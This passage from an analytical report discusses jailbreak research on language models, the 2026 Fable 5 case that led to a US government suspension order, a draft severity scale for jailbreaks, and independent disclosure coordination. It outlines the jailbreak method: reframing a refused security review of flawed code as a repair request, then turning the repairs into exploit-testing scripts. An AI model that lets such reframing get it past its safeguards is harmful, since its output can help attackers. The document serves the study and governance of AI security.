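Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, largely for the reasons Schwinn and colleagues gave. Skilled people can make up for some of the weakness of automated searches, but their work is expensive and hard to repeat.

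When a published jailbreak stops working on a closed commercial chatbot, outsiders usually can't tell why. The company might have improved the model's safety training, added a classifier or blocked that particular prompt. Only the first two would be likely to protect against other attacks. Rando and colleagues therefore separate the security of a product from scientific knowledge of how to make models secure. A company can make its product more secure without adding to that knowledge.

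AISI's results are good evidence that one system resisted experts for longer than another, but AISI did not name the two systems or isolate the effect of each safeguard. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers add more to scientific understanding because they explain the design and measure its drawbacks. However, other researchers can't examine the deployed classifiers directly or run old versions for comparison.

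Jailbreak results can quickly become impossible to repeat. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. By the time the paper appeared on 16 June, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from all its customers, and the model returned in July with a new classifier.

### The Fable 5 case

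Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive computer security work. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and did not find a universal jailbreak.

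On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

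Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. In its statement that day, the company described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account, which made the finding sound somewhat more serious than the first statement had. Researchers at Amazon had found the technique, and in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

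Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. Willison quotes her account, which is similar to Anthropic's. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, since software defenders have to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code.

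Axios reported that one way to end the dispute would be to make Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak, but added that this might not be possible. Anthropic had said much the same at launch and in its statement on the order. It suspected that no company could currently achieve perfect resistance, and expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could hardly release new models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested supports the claim.

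Axios also described personality clashes between the company and the administration, and quoted an anonymous source who suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to settle the matter. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

Anthropic trained another classifier to detect the technique and says the classifier now blocks it more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users lost some useful help with code because of a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's own account, had given attackers nothing new. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

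### No agreed measure of severity

Both sides could agree that a jailbreak existed and still disagree about whether it justified withdrawing a model. Software engineers rate vulnerabilities on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but jailbreaks had no equivalent. An attack success rate would not have helped, because it counts an answer that any other model would give the same as one that only the most capable model could give.

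Anthropic published a draft scale in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The sum determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no advantage over existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other ratings would have been. The Fable 5 jailbreak would apparently have gotten level 0 if Anthropic's tests of other models were right.

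The same jailbreak can be assigned a different severity level as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If the model had found it before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but a competitor's badly protected model is presumably also an existing tool, so one company's weak safeguards could make jailbreaks of everyone else's models seem less serious.

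The scale also rates availability, from zero for a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential to the highest rating for one that is already public. Publishing full instructions for a jailbreak could therefore raise its severity, though a developer who learns of the jailbreak can also fix the vulnerability.

A common scale would leave open who applies it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft but object that companies now grade reports about their own products, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to play down the results. They want published criteria and a right of appeal to an independent expert. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system as rating jailbreaks by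 the abilities they give an attacker, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use.

### Where defenders get their knowledge

Most of the fixes that companies have disclosed for the best-protected systems came after experts tested the live product. Amazon's report led to Fable 5's new classifier in less than three weeks, and AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to update its safeguards. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used at Anthropic also came from bounty hunters and expert testers, not academic papers. These testers attack the whole system, including the classifiers, and a developer can use what they find immediately. Academic attacks on open models without classifiers can't reveal weaknesses in a deployed system's classifiers.

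Academic research contributed more to the design of the defences. Linear probes came from research on how models represent information, and the idea of testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it came from years of failed defences for image classifiers. But neither depended on researchers continually publishing slightly better jailbreaks.

Developers of the weaker systems, by contrast, could protect their users by applying published work. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its July test belonged to a known class of attack, and that some other company was already using a defence against it. DeepSeek's failure to block a public jailbreak of its previous model is an even clearer example. Another paper on the same weaknesses would add little. Comparisons like FAR.AI's may be more useful here than new attacks, because they let customers and governments see which companies have fallen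 behind.

Expert testing does not fully replace public research. AISI published its automated attack as a paper, so others could learn that the strongest classifiers shared a weakness and that account monitoring might help. Much other expert work stays secret under the companies' confidentiality agreements, and it isn't clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is allowed to tell the other companies. Each developer may then have to discover the same weakness separately, and academics may spend months on a problem a company has already solved.

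Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and allow publication after a limited delay. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre, although companies can still choose whether to respond.
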